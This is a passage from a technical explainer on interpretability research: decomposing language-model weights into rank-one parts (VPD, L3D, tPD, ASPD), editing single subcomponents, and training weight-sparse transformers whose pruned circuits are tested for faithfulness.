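score(t, s) = Σ (V_q·x_t) · (U_q · R U_k) · (V_k·x_s)

Here x_t and x_s are the activations at the two positions, V_q and V_k are the read directions, and U_q and U_k are the head's sections of the write vectors. R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the positions, which is how this model encodes word order. The first and last factors measure how strongly the two positions activate the pair. The middle factor depends only on the weights and the distance. Layer 1 has 15 query and 48 key subcomponents alive, so there are 720 pairs to examine.

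Bushnaq and colleagues used this to study a common behaviour, attention to the previous token. Head 1 of layer 1 does it most clearly, with about 60% of its attention on the previous token, but other heads in the layer also do it. The obvious candidates were query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329, which have the largest weights in their matrices. In several heads, the middle factor for this pair is high at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones.

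Removing query subcomponent 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that normally attend to them. Removing any other query subcomponent made no distinguishable difference to the average attention pattern. Subtracting only the 316–329 pair's contribution to the attention scores also destroyed the attention to recent tokens. This is good causal evidence that one pair of rank-one parts produces the behaviour across heads.

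The model needs query subcomponent 316 on 96.7% of tokens and key subcomponent 329 on 99.8%. Both remained after training despite the frequency penalty because removing them would harm the output at nearly every position. Splitting such a subcomponent into separate ones for different kinds of text would not lower the penalty if the network uses the whole subcomponent on all of them.

Query subcomponent 316 also combines with key subcomponent 119 to direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. The distance varies by head, from a few tokens back in heads 0 and 5 to many tokens back in head 4. Key subcomponent 119 matters on 16% of tokens, including punctuation, brackets, newlines and some common connecting words. A query subcomponent's role thus depends on the key subcomponent it is paired with, so a single label for it can be misleading.

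Some query parts are much more selective. Subcomponent 308, whose weights lie mainly in heads 3 and 5, reacts strongly to most forms of verbs such as "be", "seem" and "remain", but its causal importance is usually high only when the verb follows a word like "it", "there" or "here", as in "there is a problem". On "she was", it reacts but no key matches it, so removing it makes little difference. This is why the researchers look at both a subcomponent's reading and its causal importance.

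The method may have made the sharing between heads look neater than it is. If six heads read the same direction at the same positions, one subcomponent can represent all six, whereas six separate ones would incur six times the importance penalty. VPD would then join them even if each head used the information differently. A comparison of what the heads pass on suggests that they read largely different information from the earlier position, with about as much overlap as random matrices would have. The researchers call this evidence weak, but it is consistent with the heads sharing a rule for which positions to attend to while taking different information from them.

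### Editing one write direction

If a subcomponent has a clear function, changing its write direction should change the model's behaviour predictably. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with emoticons. They found six subcomponents in layer 2 that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but barely respond to the same character elsewhere. They picked one and tried to make the model complete every emoticon as the surprised face ":o".

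The edit replaces the subcomponent's write vector U with a new one:

W′ = W − (U + α·o)Vᵀ

Here o is the unit vector that raises the probability of the token "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. The subtraction replaces the old subcomponent UVᵀ with −α·o·Vᵀ. The minus sign is needed because this subcomponent's reading V·a is negative on emoticons, and the two negatives cancel.

The edit worked as intended, so the team compared it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a standard fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a low-rank matrix to add to them. They trained LoRAs for the same matrix on 10 or 947 examples, with a penalty for changing the predictions on surrounding tokens. They measured unwanted changes both on the 20 tokens either side of an emoticon and across all other text.

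With 10 examples, LoRA did better than the manual edit near emoticons but worse across other text. With 947 examples, it did better on both. The manual edit needs no examples of its own, which could be useful where labelled data are scarce, but it depends on a decomposition that has already processed billions of tokens. The LoRAs also benefited from the decomposition, because the researchers used the chosen subcomponent's causal importance to find training examples.

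Bushnaq and colleagues call the case cherry-picked. They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted almost entirely to them. They also measured success only where the edited subcomponent was active, so the test leaves out any emoticons for which it was inactive. This was the first edit they tried, and they expect that a better write direction could reduce the side effects. Some of those effects may arise because layer 3 still processes the altered signal.

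### Fine-tuning by rescaling parts

In August 2026, a researcher at Goodfire edited the model by using gradient descent to adjust the strength of existing subcomponents from the same decomposition, rather than writing new directions by hand. He aimed to raise the model's cross-entropy on German to about 10.83, the level of random guessing, while raising its cross-entropy on English by less than 0.1.

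He began with the 16 subcomponents that ranked highest for German. When there was little German training text, rescaling them damaged English less than a rank-one LoRA did, but LoRA caught up and then did better as the amount of text grew. Both methods often ruined French, Spanish and Italian as well, because the training had mistakenly protected only English. The rescaling may have done so because most of the 16 subcomponents, according to their labels, responded to foreign languages in general. Only one label mentioned German alone.

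Rescaling only that subcomponent, in the value matrix of layer 3, worked better. It met the target after training on four German tokens, whereas rank-one and rank-four LoRAs needed 32. In its better solution, training reversed the subcomponent's sign and left French and Spanish almost unharmed. A LoRA confined to the same matrix still damaged both languages, so the choice of matrix does not fully explain the advantage. The single-subcomponent edit did harm Italian, and a closer look indicated that the subcomponent, which had been labeled as German, also responds to Italian.

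The count of four tokens understates the data the method needed, as the researcher acknowledged, because the decomposition and labelling had already used plenty of German text. Rescaling can also only strengthen, weaken or reverse what the model has already learned. The experiment didn't compare the method with sparse autoencoders, which would also have had the advantage of seeing German text beforehand. VPD doesn't train for reversing a subcomponent's sign, because its masks only range from 0 to 1. The mild side effects on French and Spanish are therefore an observation about this one subcomponent, and the ablation losses give no reason to expect the same from others.

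## Other choices of rank and sparsity: gradients, target data and activations

Decomposing even a small language model with VPD takes a lot of computation. Three other methods look for low-rank parts that few inputs need, but each relaxes one or more of VPD's requirements. Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D), which is older than SPD and VPD, explains a network's gradients instead of its weights. Targeted Parameter Decomposition (tPD) splits up only the weights that matter for chosen inputs. Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD) checks each matrix's output instead of the whole model's output.

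### Decomposing gradients

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) assumes that, for any one input, most changes to the weights don't affect the output. The changes that do affect it show up in that input's gradient. The paper's method, L3D, therefore looks for directions in weight space, called subnetworks, so that it can reconstruct each input's gradient from just a few of them.

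For each input, L3D picks another input at random and uses the network's output on it as a reference. It measures the divergence D between the two outputs, using squared error for toy networks and KL divergence for models that output probabilities. It then computes the gradient ∇D with respect to the weights. An encoder V_in turns this gradient, which has one entry per weight, into one number per subnetwork. L3D keeps the largest 10% of these numbers across the batch, and a decoder V_out rebuilds the gradient from them. Training adjusts V_in and V_out to reduce

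L = ‖∇D − V_out Λ V_in ∇D‖ / ‖∇D‖

where Λ sets the unselected numbers to zero. A loss of 40% means that the error is 40% as long as the gradient itself. Because D is a single number, L3D needs only one backward pass per input, whereas APD needed one for every output.

The 2-by-2 identity matrix shows how this differs from splitting the weights. If the input is (3, 0), the reference output is (0, 2) and D is the squared distance between the outputs, the gradient is a matrix with the rows (18, 0) and (−12, 0). The −12 belongs to a weight that is zero in the identity matrix, and appears because raising that weight would bring the output closer to the reference. A subnetwork is thus a direction in which the network could usefully change, and not necessarily a part of the network. L3D also scales every subnetwork to length one and leaves its sign arbitrary, so the subnetworks need not add up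 to the original weights.

### Tucker decomposition and higher ranks

Storing a full-sized direction for every subnetwork would take as much memory as in APD, so L3D uses Tucker decompositions to save memory. These extend low-rank factorisation to tensors, which are tables of numbers that can have more than two dimensions. The weights of an image network, for example, often form a four-dimensional table: output channel, input channel, height and width.

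A Tucker decomposition writes a tensor as a small core tensor G and one factor matrix per dimension. With three dimensions, each entry is

T_ijk = Σ_a Σ_b Σ_c G_abc · A_ia · B_jb · C_kc

The columns of A, B and C are the directions available along each dimension, and the core sets the strength of every combination. For an ordinary matrix, the formula reduces to A G Bᵀ. A 1-by-1 core gives an outer product, and an r-by-r core gives a matrix of rank at most r. With a 25-by-25 core, storing a 256-by-256 matrix takes 13,425 numbers instead of 65,536.

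In L3D, the experimenter sets a hard rank limit, which can be above one, by choosing the size of the core. The limit applies to each weight matrix separately, but one subnetwork can still span several matrices.

Chrisman and colleagues first tried rank-one subnetworks on the pentagon network and recovered all five features, with a loss of 19%. They attribute the loss to interference between features that are active at the same time. Each weight in that network serves only one feature, so they built a harder network with ten inputs, five hidden dimensions and ten outputs. For an input x, it must return Ax, where A is a matrix of random numbers between 0 and 3. Every output mixes all the inputs, so circuits for different inputs share weights.

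L3D split this network into ten rank-one subnetworks, one per input, with a loss of 6.4%. The researchers then multiplied the weights along each subnetwork's path to estimate the entries of A. The estimates correlated closely with the true values (r² = 0.92), although the scale of each subnetwork is arbitrary.

The L3D paper also tests higher ranks, using a similar network with 30 inputs in six groups of five, where all the inputs in a group are on or off together. The expected result was six subnetworks of rank five. When allowed eight subnetworks of rank three, L3D found one per group and left two unused. Without the spare subnetworks, training often got stuck.

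Rank-one subnetworks did almost as well as rank-five ones in this test, possibly because all five of a group's inputs are positive when the group is on. If those inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average direction accounts for four fifths of their expected squared length, and a rank-one subnetwork can read that direction. The result therefore shows that gradient reconstruction can be a weak guide to a circuit's true rank, not that each group's circuit has rank one.

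### Where local gradients run out

L3D did worse on a network with four hidden layers that squares each of five inputs. It found one subnetwork per input, but the loss was 32%. Chrisman and colleagues blame much of the error on keeping only 10% of the numbers, which with five subnetworks allows an average of half a subnetwork per sample. Moving the weights along one subnetwork mostly changed its corresponding output, though large moves began to affect the other outputs.

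They also decomposed one attention block of a small language model trained on children's stories. With 100 subnetworks, the loss was 40%, but many subnetworks still had a recognisable role, such as predicting "you" after "Thank" or "head" after "shook his". For one block of an image network, the loss was lower, at 23%, but 40% of the subnetworks were never used and many of the others were harder to interpret. The researchers did little tuning and describe these results as mainly qualitative.

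L3D shares APD's weakness with large changes, because a gradient describes only small ones. Chrisman and colleagues hope that random references will average out some of the resulting errors. But random references cannot fix APD's problem with attention heads that focus almost entirely on one position, because the reference only determines which differences in the output matter and does not affect how strongly the output responds to each weight.

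### Decomposing only what chosen inputs need

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* showed that SPD can run on two sentences, but so little data leaves much of a decomposition undetermined. Suppose all inputs to the identity matrix lie along e₁. The subcomponent e₁·(1, 7)ᵀ gives the right output for all of them, because the second entry of its read vector is always multiplied by zero. Other subcomponents can cancel the 7 in the sum without being needed on any of these inputs. But deleting e₁·(1, 7)ᵀ from the identity matrix would change the output for the input e₂ from (0, 1) to (−7, 1).

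Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, avoid this by training on two streams of data. The target data are the inputs to explain, and the non-target data are ordinary examples from the model's training distribution. tPD replaces each weight matrix W with

W′ = m₁U₁V₁ᵀ + … + m_C U_C V_Cᵀ + m_Δ·Δ

where the m's are masks and Δ is W minus the sum of all the subcomponents. VPD has the same remainder but penalises its size until almost nothing is left. tPD leaves its size and rank free, so Δ can hold everything that the target data don't need.

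On target data, an optimiser chooses damaging masks for Δ and the unneeded subcomponents, so the needed subcomponents must produce the output without relying on Δ. On non-target data, Δ stays fully on and tPD randomly masks only the subcomponents. The importance penalty applies to both kinds of data, with twice the weight on non-target data.

In the example, Δ would contain a −7 to cancel the 7 in the subcomponent. A non-target input along e₂ would then produce a wrong output whenever the subcomponent's mask fell below 1. The subcomponent would therefore count as important on that input and incur a penalty, which training can avoid by reducing the 7 to zero. Mechanisms that are needed only on non-target data also move into Δ, because Δ incurs no importance penalty.

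Vigouroux and Sharkey list no frequency penalty among their losses, but the penalty on non-target data has part of the same effect. If a subcomponent combined a target circuit with an unrelated circuit for other text, it would be penalized on all that other text. Moving the unrelated circuit into Δ would avoid that penalty. However, nothing comparable separates two circuits that are both used on the target data.

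### Savings and checks

On the one-layer compressed-computation network with 100 inputs, Vigouroux and Sharkey chose three inputs as the target. tPD found exactly three subcomponents in the input matrix. It worked with as few as five slots per matrix, whereas the full decomposition needs at least 100. It also converged in about 500 steps instead of 2,500.

They then extracted the parts of the 67-million-weight model that process CSS, a language for styling web pages. This took about 7% as many arithmetic operations as the full VPD run. The targeted run was shorter (50,000 steps instead of 400,000), had room for about 6,600 subcomponents instead of 38,912, and used a smaller predictor. It found 1,638 subcomponents, of which about 90 were needed per token of CSS.

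To check the result, the researchers ran a model made only of these subcomponents. Its KL divergence from the original was about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tried. Even 0.6 is a substantial difference, so the extracted model is only a rough copy on CSS too. Some of its subcomponents are very specific, however. One responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python, and deleting it from the full model made the model worse at CSS but barely affected the other languages.

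They also used a much narrower target of two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". Two runs with different random seeds agreed well, especially on what the subcomponents read, but less well on the write vectors in the query and key matrices. When they decomposed each prompt separately, 69 of the 77 subcomponents from the joint run had a strong match in at least one of the separate runs: 18 only for numpy, 19 only for pandas and 32 for both. These checks show that the method gives consistent results, but not that the results are correct.

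The editing tests give more direct evidence. In a larger model with 12 layers and 85 million weights outside its embeddings, tPD found 248 subcomponents for the same two prompts. Deleting the subcomponents specific to one prompt removed that prompt's completion and barely changed the model's predictions on other text (KL divergence below 0.01). When the researchers ran the decomposition without non-target data or Δ, deleting any of the resulting subcomponents had heavy side effects.

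Vigouroux and Sharkey also swapped the write vectors of a numpy subcomponent and a pandas subcomponent, after adjusting their lengths. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and most other predictions hardly changed. Training does not optimise for such a swap, so its success is good evidence that the subcomponents carry these associations. However, they tried it on only two pairs, and short memorised phrases are easier to edit than general knowledge.

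### The price of a narrow target

A targeted subcomponent may be only part of a larger mechanism. When Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the pentagon network with an identity matrix in the middle, targeting one feature gave a rank-one slice of the identity, while targeting three features gave the whole rank-two block.

Narrow data can also merge mechanisms. If two subcomponents in one matrix are always needed together and their readings are constant, a single subcomponent can replace both. For the two import prompts, the full VPD decomposition of the 67-million-weight model needs 1,708 subcomponents, while the targeted one needs 77. The targeted result is easier to read, but it shows less about how the model handles these prompts as part of its wider computation.

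Another problem arises when two mechanisms do the same job, because the importance penalty favours keeping just one and the other ends up in Δ. If someone then deletes the visible mechanism to erase a fact, the hidden one may still supply it. VPD has this problem too, but tPD makes the hidden mechanism harder to find because it never splits up Δ.

Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for such duplicates by deleting each subcomponent from the full model and from a model made only of the active ones. If the deletion does much more damage in the smaller model, something in the full model probably compensates for it. They found signs of hidden duplicates in the CSS decomposition but not in the 12-layer import decomposition. The test works only for a small fraction of subcomponents, so the second result is weak evidence that the import decomposition has no hidden duplicates.

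### Tying each part to an activation feature

VPD evaluates a decomposition by the model's final output, which may be dozens of layers away from the matrix being decomposed. *Weights Read and Write Features* proposes ASPD, which uses the output of the matrix itself. ASPD also links each rank-one part to an activation feature, in the sense used for sparse autoencoders.

An encoder reads the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. For each token, the encoder produces one number per part, and top-k selection keeps about 32 of these numbers and sets the rest to zero. ASPD uses the remaining numbers twice. A decoder must rebuild the residual stream r from them, as in a sparse autoencoder, so each number comes to represent a feature. The same numbers decide which parts are active: the gate s is 1 if a part's number is positive and 0 otherwise. The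 active parts must reproduce y = Wx, the output of the matrix:

ŷ = Σ s_c · (v_c·x) · u_c

loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ·‖r − r̂‖²

Here r̂ is the rebuilt residual stream. The experiments gave both terms equal weight after scaling them by the variance of what they reconstruct.

For most matrices, the encoder reads the residual stream before the matrix acts, so each part is linked to a feature that the part reads. For the output matrix of an attention layer, the encoder reads the stream afterwards, so each part is linked to a feature that the part writes. Sharing one number between a feature and a part is a substitute that needs less compute than the ideal method, which is to measure how removing each part affects each feature, or the reverse. With 24,576 of each, that would mean measuring about 600 million pairs at every training step.

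ASPD has no frequency penalty, but the link to features may discourage some of the fusions that the penalty targets. If one part read two unrelated directions, its single number would have to represent both in the residual stream, and the decoder could not separate them. This effect depends on how finely the encoder divides the activations, so ASPD may also show the feature splitting seen in sparse autoencoders.

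### What ASPD gives up

ASPD drops the requirement that the parts add up to W, and it does not train them to withstand arbitrary ablations. In the identity example, if the gate of e₁·(1, 7)ᵀ opens only for inputs along e₁, the 7 never affects the loss. But deleting the part from W would still damage the outputs for inputs along e₂, because the original matrix has no gates.

The researchers left these two losses out after testing them on a transcoder trained to imitate a single matrix. In their framework, a transcoder is a parameter decomposition in which one direction both reads the input and determines when a part is active, whereas ASPD separates the two roles. On GPT-2 small, the transcoder's intruder detection score fell from 0.54 to 0.45 with the weight-sum loss and to 0.18 with an ablation loss, slightly below the 0.2 expected from guessing. They did not run the same test on ASPD, and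 they still think ablation losses could make parts easier to edit independently.

### The comparison with VPD on larger models

The researchers compared the methods on one matrix from each of three models: GPT-2 small, Google's Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion weights) and Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B (about 8 billion). Each method used 24,576 parts for GPT-2 and 36,864 for the others, and was trained on 2 billion tokens.

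They scored the parts by intruder detection and by an editing test. For the editing test, they trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output, chose one of its features and deleted the parts that affected it most. They then measured the share of the total change that fell on that feature and divided it by the share when random parts were deleted, so a ratio of 1 is no better than random.

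| Model | Intruder: ASPD | Intruder: transcoder | Intruder: VPD | Editing: ASPD | Editing: transcoder | Editing: VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 6.7 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

VPD scored at or barely above chance on the two larger models. Its parts in Gemma also responded to heavily overlapping sets of tokens. Counting only importances above 0.1 as active raised VPD's intruder score on GPT-2 to 0.53, about the same as the transcoder's, but left it at 0.22 for Gemma and 0.26 for Qwen. Automatically adjusting the importance penalty did not help, and adding ASPD's local loss to VPD improved the intruder scores only slightly.

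These results are a serious warning about applying VPD to larger models, but they may understate what VPD can do. The VPD runs used the same starting coefficient for the importance penalty on all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues consider that coefficient one of the most sensitive settings. The runs also used less than a sixth as much text as the decomposition of the 67-million-weight model.

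The editing test also misses side effects at tokens where the chosen feature is inactive, because it measures changes only where the feature is active, while deleting a part changes the matrix at every token. It defines success in terms of sparse-autoencoder features, which resemble the features ASPD learns during training. It doesn't test whether the parts can be removed in any combination, which is what VPD trains for.

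So far, the evidence for scaling to 8 billion weights comes from a single matrix. The largest complete ASPD decomposition covers all 72 attention and neuron matrices of GPT-2 small, with 6,144 parts per matrix and 442,368 in total. The researchers used it to study how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier work had identified the attention heads involved.

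In one of these heads, ASPD found a query part that responds to names and a key part that responds to tokens following names. Deleting both stopped the head attending from the second "John" to the word after the first. This links a known behaviour to particular weights, although knowing the circuit beforehand made the relevant parts easier to find. The decomposition was also coarser than the researchers wanted, because they found no part specific to the token after "John" and none specific to "Mary".

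The methods differ from VPD as follows:

| Method | What the parts must reproduce | Do they sum to the original weights? | Rank limit | Frequency penalty or substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L3D | each input's gradient | no | fixed in advance, can exceed one | none; top-k selection |
| tPD | the model's output on target data | only with Δ, which can be large | one, except for Δ | none; importance penalty on non-target data |
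| ASPD | the output of each matrix | no | one | none; top-k selection and a linked feature |
| VPD | the model's output | yes, with a very small remainder | one, except for the remainder | frequency penalty |

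## Language models trained with mostly zero weights

The decomposition methods look for simple parts in a network that has already been trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained language models in which most weights are exactly zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. Researchers can try to trace the nonzero weights directly, without first splitting the model into parts.

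### How training enforces the zeros

The models are transformers that predict Python code. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, called channels. After each update, the training code keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps the same fraction of every matrix and also applies this rule to biases and token embeddings. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

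Gradient descent still computes an update for every weight, so a zeroed weight becomes non-zero again if its update makes it larger than the smallest weight being kept. Training starts with all weights in use, and the limit on non-zero weights tightens gradually, usually reaching its target halfway through the run. In a small test, a smooth penalty on the number of non-zero weights gave slightly worse predictions than this hard limit at every level of sparsity.

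Some features of the models soften the constraint. Each neuron normally keeps at least four weights, which reduces the chance that it goes dead. A full table of about 4.2 million entries for which token tends to follow which adds directly to the prediction, so the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs. The models also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at several points in each layer.

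Keeping most weights at zero makes it harder to spread a concept over many channels. A neuron needs 100 nonzero weights to read a concept stored across 100 channels, but only one if the concept has its own channel. With 2,048 channels and 1% of the weights nonzero, a neuron can read about 20 channels on average.

### From a model to a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could still do each task. A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one residual channel. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads one residual channel and writes to another forms a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

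The search gives each node a switch. A node that is off always outputs its average activation over the training text (mean ablation). Gradient descent adjusts the switches to reduce the task error plus a penalty for every node left on. The same switches apply to all prompts and positions, whereas VPD selects subcomponents separately at each position. The target is a cross-entropy of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. Because the result depends heavily on the search settings, the team ran the search 256 times for each model and task.

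### Closing a string

In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

The circuit starts at the opening token, which is a bracket followed by a single or double quotation mark. Two neurons in the first neuron layer respond to this token. One is positive for both kinds of mark and so detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Both results go into the residual stream, where an attention head in layer 10 uses the first as its key and the second as its value.

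At the last token, the head's query is a positive constant, so the head attends most strongly to the opening mark, where the key is highest. It copies a positive number if the string opened with a double mark and a negative number if it opened with a single one. The sign determines which closing mark becomes more likely.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit. The team hopes that such short lists of connections will eventually let researchers find circuits without choosing a task first. However, the description is incomplete for ordinary code. Replacing the query with a constant throughout the training text caused about 18% as much damage as deleting it, so the query's variation matters a little elsewhere.

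### A circuit that predicts mistakes

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the tokens so far. A later head makes the model output two closing brackets if the average exceeds a threshold.

An average is an unreliable way to count brackets because it shrinks as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so a threshold between them can separate nested lists from flat ones. Among 40 tokens, two brackets give only 0.05, which falls below that threshold, so the model would treat the list as flat. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and the unpruned model did. They also made it close a flat list twice by placing unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. The long-list failure also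 appeared in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that the method is not unique to the sparse model.

This circuit is less tidy than the first. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The simplified account leaves out dozens of other neurons and attention channels, which have another 1,217 edges. The researchers also removed some apparently redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. They warn that this step can hide superposition, although their checks suggested it was harmless here.

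For a third task, the researchers believe the model tracks a variable's type in two steps. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value, and a later head uses the name to find that place again. They chose all three tasks because they seemed simple, and spent about a day of work on each.

### Smaller circuits at a high price

The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with equal accuracy on ordinary code. Deleting only a circuit severely damaged the model's performance on the task, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

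The main measure of size is the number of edges, which favors the sparse model. If 20 nodes feed 20 others, a dense model has 400 edges between them, while a model with only 1% of its weights nonzero would average four if the nodes were chosen at random. A circuit's nodes are probably better connected than that, but part of the 16-fold difference may come from the zeros rather than from a simpler algorithm.

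Making a model of fixed size sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Making the model wider while holding the number of non-zero weights constant shrinks the circuits and improves the predictions, since the same number of connections can spread over more neurons and channels. The team had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Longer training improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

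Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros don't fit these blocks. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Training also computes gradients for all the weights that end up at zero. The researchers expect improvements but think sparse models of this kind will probably never be as efficient as dense ones, so nobody is likely to build a leading model this way. In a later post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the team says that having to train a new model is a downside, but they accept it because it makes the circuits "really clean".

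### Bridges to an existing model

The language models people use are dense, so Gao and colleagues also tried to link a sparse model to a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, placed before every attention and neuron layer, that translate either model's activations into the other's. Some forward passes during training start in one model and cross a bridge to finish in the other, and the final prediction is trained to match the dense model's. Each of these passes crosses only once, although the team would ideally have trained on every mixture of sparse and dense layers.

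They tested the bridges on two pairs of four-layer models. In the first pair, they found a sparse channel that represents the type of quotation mark, changed it from double to single, and carried the change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single closing mark rose steeply. In the second pair, they changed a channel that marks lines beginning with words such as "if" and "while", which should end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to add a colon, but the effect was weaker.

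The bridges can translate at least some features. That doesn't show that the dense model computes with those features in the same way as the sparse model, and the team calls the results preliminary. To save computation, they suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow range of text, such as examples of deception or refusal. tPD similarly decomposes only the parts of a network needed for chosen inputs.

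### Readable circuits that the model may not use

In early 2026, Drori, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, repeated the main experiments and questioned the pruning (*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*). He trained two-layer models on simple stories, keeping between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 weights non-zero. He used three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and choosing between a full stop and a question mark.

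The basic result mostly held. The sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. Drori measured circuit size in nodes instead of edges, so the zero weights alone don't explain the difference. The circuits also looked interpretable, and he then ran four tests of whether they matched what the full model does.

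He first made up a task that the model had never learned. After "when leo went to the woods," the right answer was "is", and after the same words with a female name it was "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The made-up task was harder than the real pronoun task, which needed about ten nodes, but the circuit can't be a mechanism that the model uses to solve the task, because the model never learned it. Pruning can find such a circuit because it has so many to choose from. There are more than 10⁸⁷ ways to pick 30 nodes from 10,000.

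He next examined an attention head in a circuit for the real pronoun task. In the full model, this head attends strongly to the name. In the pruned circuit, it attends equally to every token, and the circuit gets the right answer only because the remaining value channels respond to little except names. The circuit therefore leaves out the step by which the model finds the name.

Some nodes also changed their function. One was negative on female names in the pruned circuit but positive on male names in the full model. Another detected questions only after pruning.

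The last test checked whether the circuits worked on new inputs. In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun must match the first name. Drori pruned on sentences where the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Of 100 runs with different random starting points, 77 reached the target accuracy, but many of these produced circuits that used only the wrong rule. Those circuits failed when both names had the same gender, although the full model gave the right pronoun in 81% of such cases.

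Normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size, is one reason a pruned circuit can perform well without working as the full model does. Removing most nodes shrinks the stream, so the final normalisation magnifies whatever is left. A few nodes that normally contribute little can then determine the answer. Fixing the scale at its value in the full model made the circuits much larger. It improved their behaviour on same-gender sentences in a model with 3,072 channels but worsened it in one with 1,024.

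Drori points out that these tests are evidence against the pruning method, not against training with zeros. They also used a different ablation from OpenAI's. He set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought that average values might have been more faithful, even though they required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The bracket circuit correctly predicted new mistakes in the full model, which is support that Drori's circuits lack. But Gao and colleagues examined only three circuits by hand, while the 16-fold figure is an average over all the tasks. It is still unknown whether that figure would hold under a stricter way of extracting circuits, and Drori lists this as a next step.

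In a reply under the post, a commenter whose wording suggests membership of the original team called the evidence about changed nodes "very crisp". The ablation results surprised this commenter, because in "our experiments" setting nodes to zero had generally given larger circuits than setting them to their average. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged in their paper that the circuits fall short of causal scrubbing, a stricter test in which irrelevant nodes take values from other inputs instead of a fixed average. Another commenter, who works on parameter decomposition, had seen similar problems when pruning graphs made with that method and proposed choosing the ablations adversarially.

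Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found a related problem in models trained to write steps of simple mathematical proofs. They compared the attention heads in circuits from a dense model and from one with 75% of its weights at zero. The circuits seemed to share most of their heads when a fixed rule broke ties in the heads' scores. The overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random, so some of the apparent agreement came from the fixed rule.

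### Explaining one weight at a time

Removing a single weight from an otherwise intact model avoids the pruning problem. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) did this for a sample of non-zero weights in the neuron layers of four models. They examined which text each weight matters for, across everything the model was trained to predict rather than a single task.

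For each weight, they collected the positions where its removal changed the prediction most. A language model read these passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short programs, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*". To test a rule, the researchers removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the rule was true. The recovery is the share of the damage that this repairs. They also restored the weight only where the rule was false, and called the share repaired the inverse. The score is

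score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Suppose removing a weight raises the cross-entropy by 0.001. If restoring it only where the rule is true leaves a rise of 0.0001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only where the rule is false leaves a rise of 0.0009, the inverse is 0.1. The score is then 0.9. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and is true at no more than half the positions. A rule that picked half the positions at random would score about 0.5.

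The researchers then tested each chosen rule on new text. The strictest measure requires a reliably high average over ten separate samples:

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

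The abstract of a workshop version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the middle column. The full paper's abstract gives 12–31%, which matches none of the columns.

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison, because they share an architecture and training text. One possible cause of the large gap between them is that single weights in the dense model usually have much smaller effects, which are hard to distinguish from noise. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed the strictest test. Using a different language model to write the rules shifted the rates by up to 30 percentage points but never changed the order of the four models.

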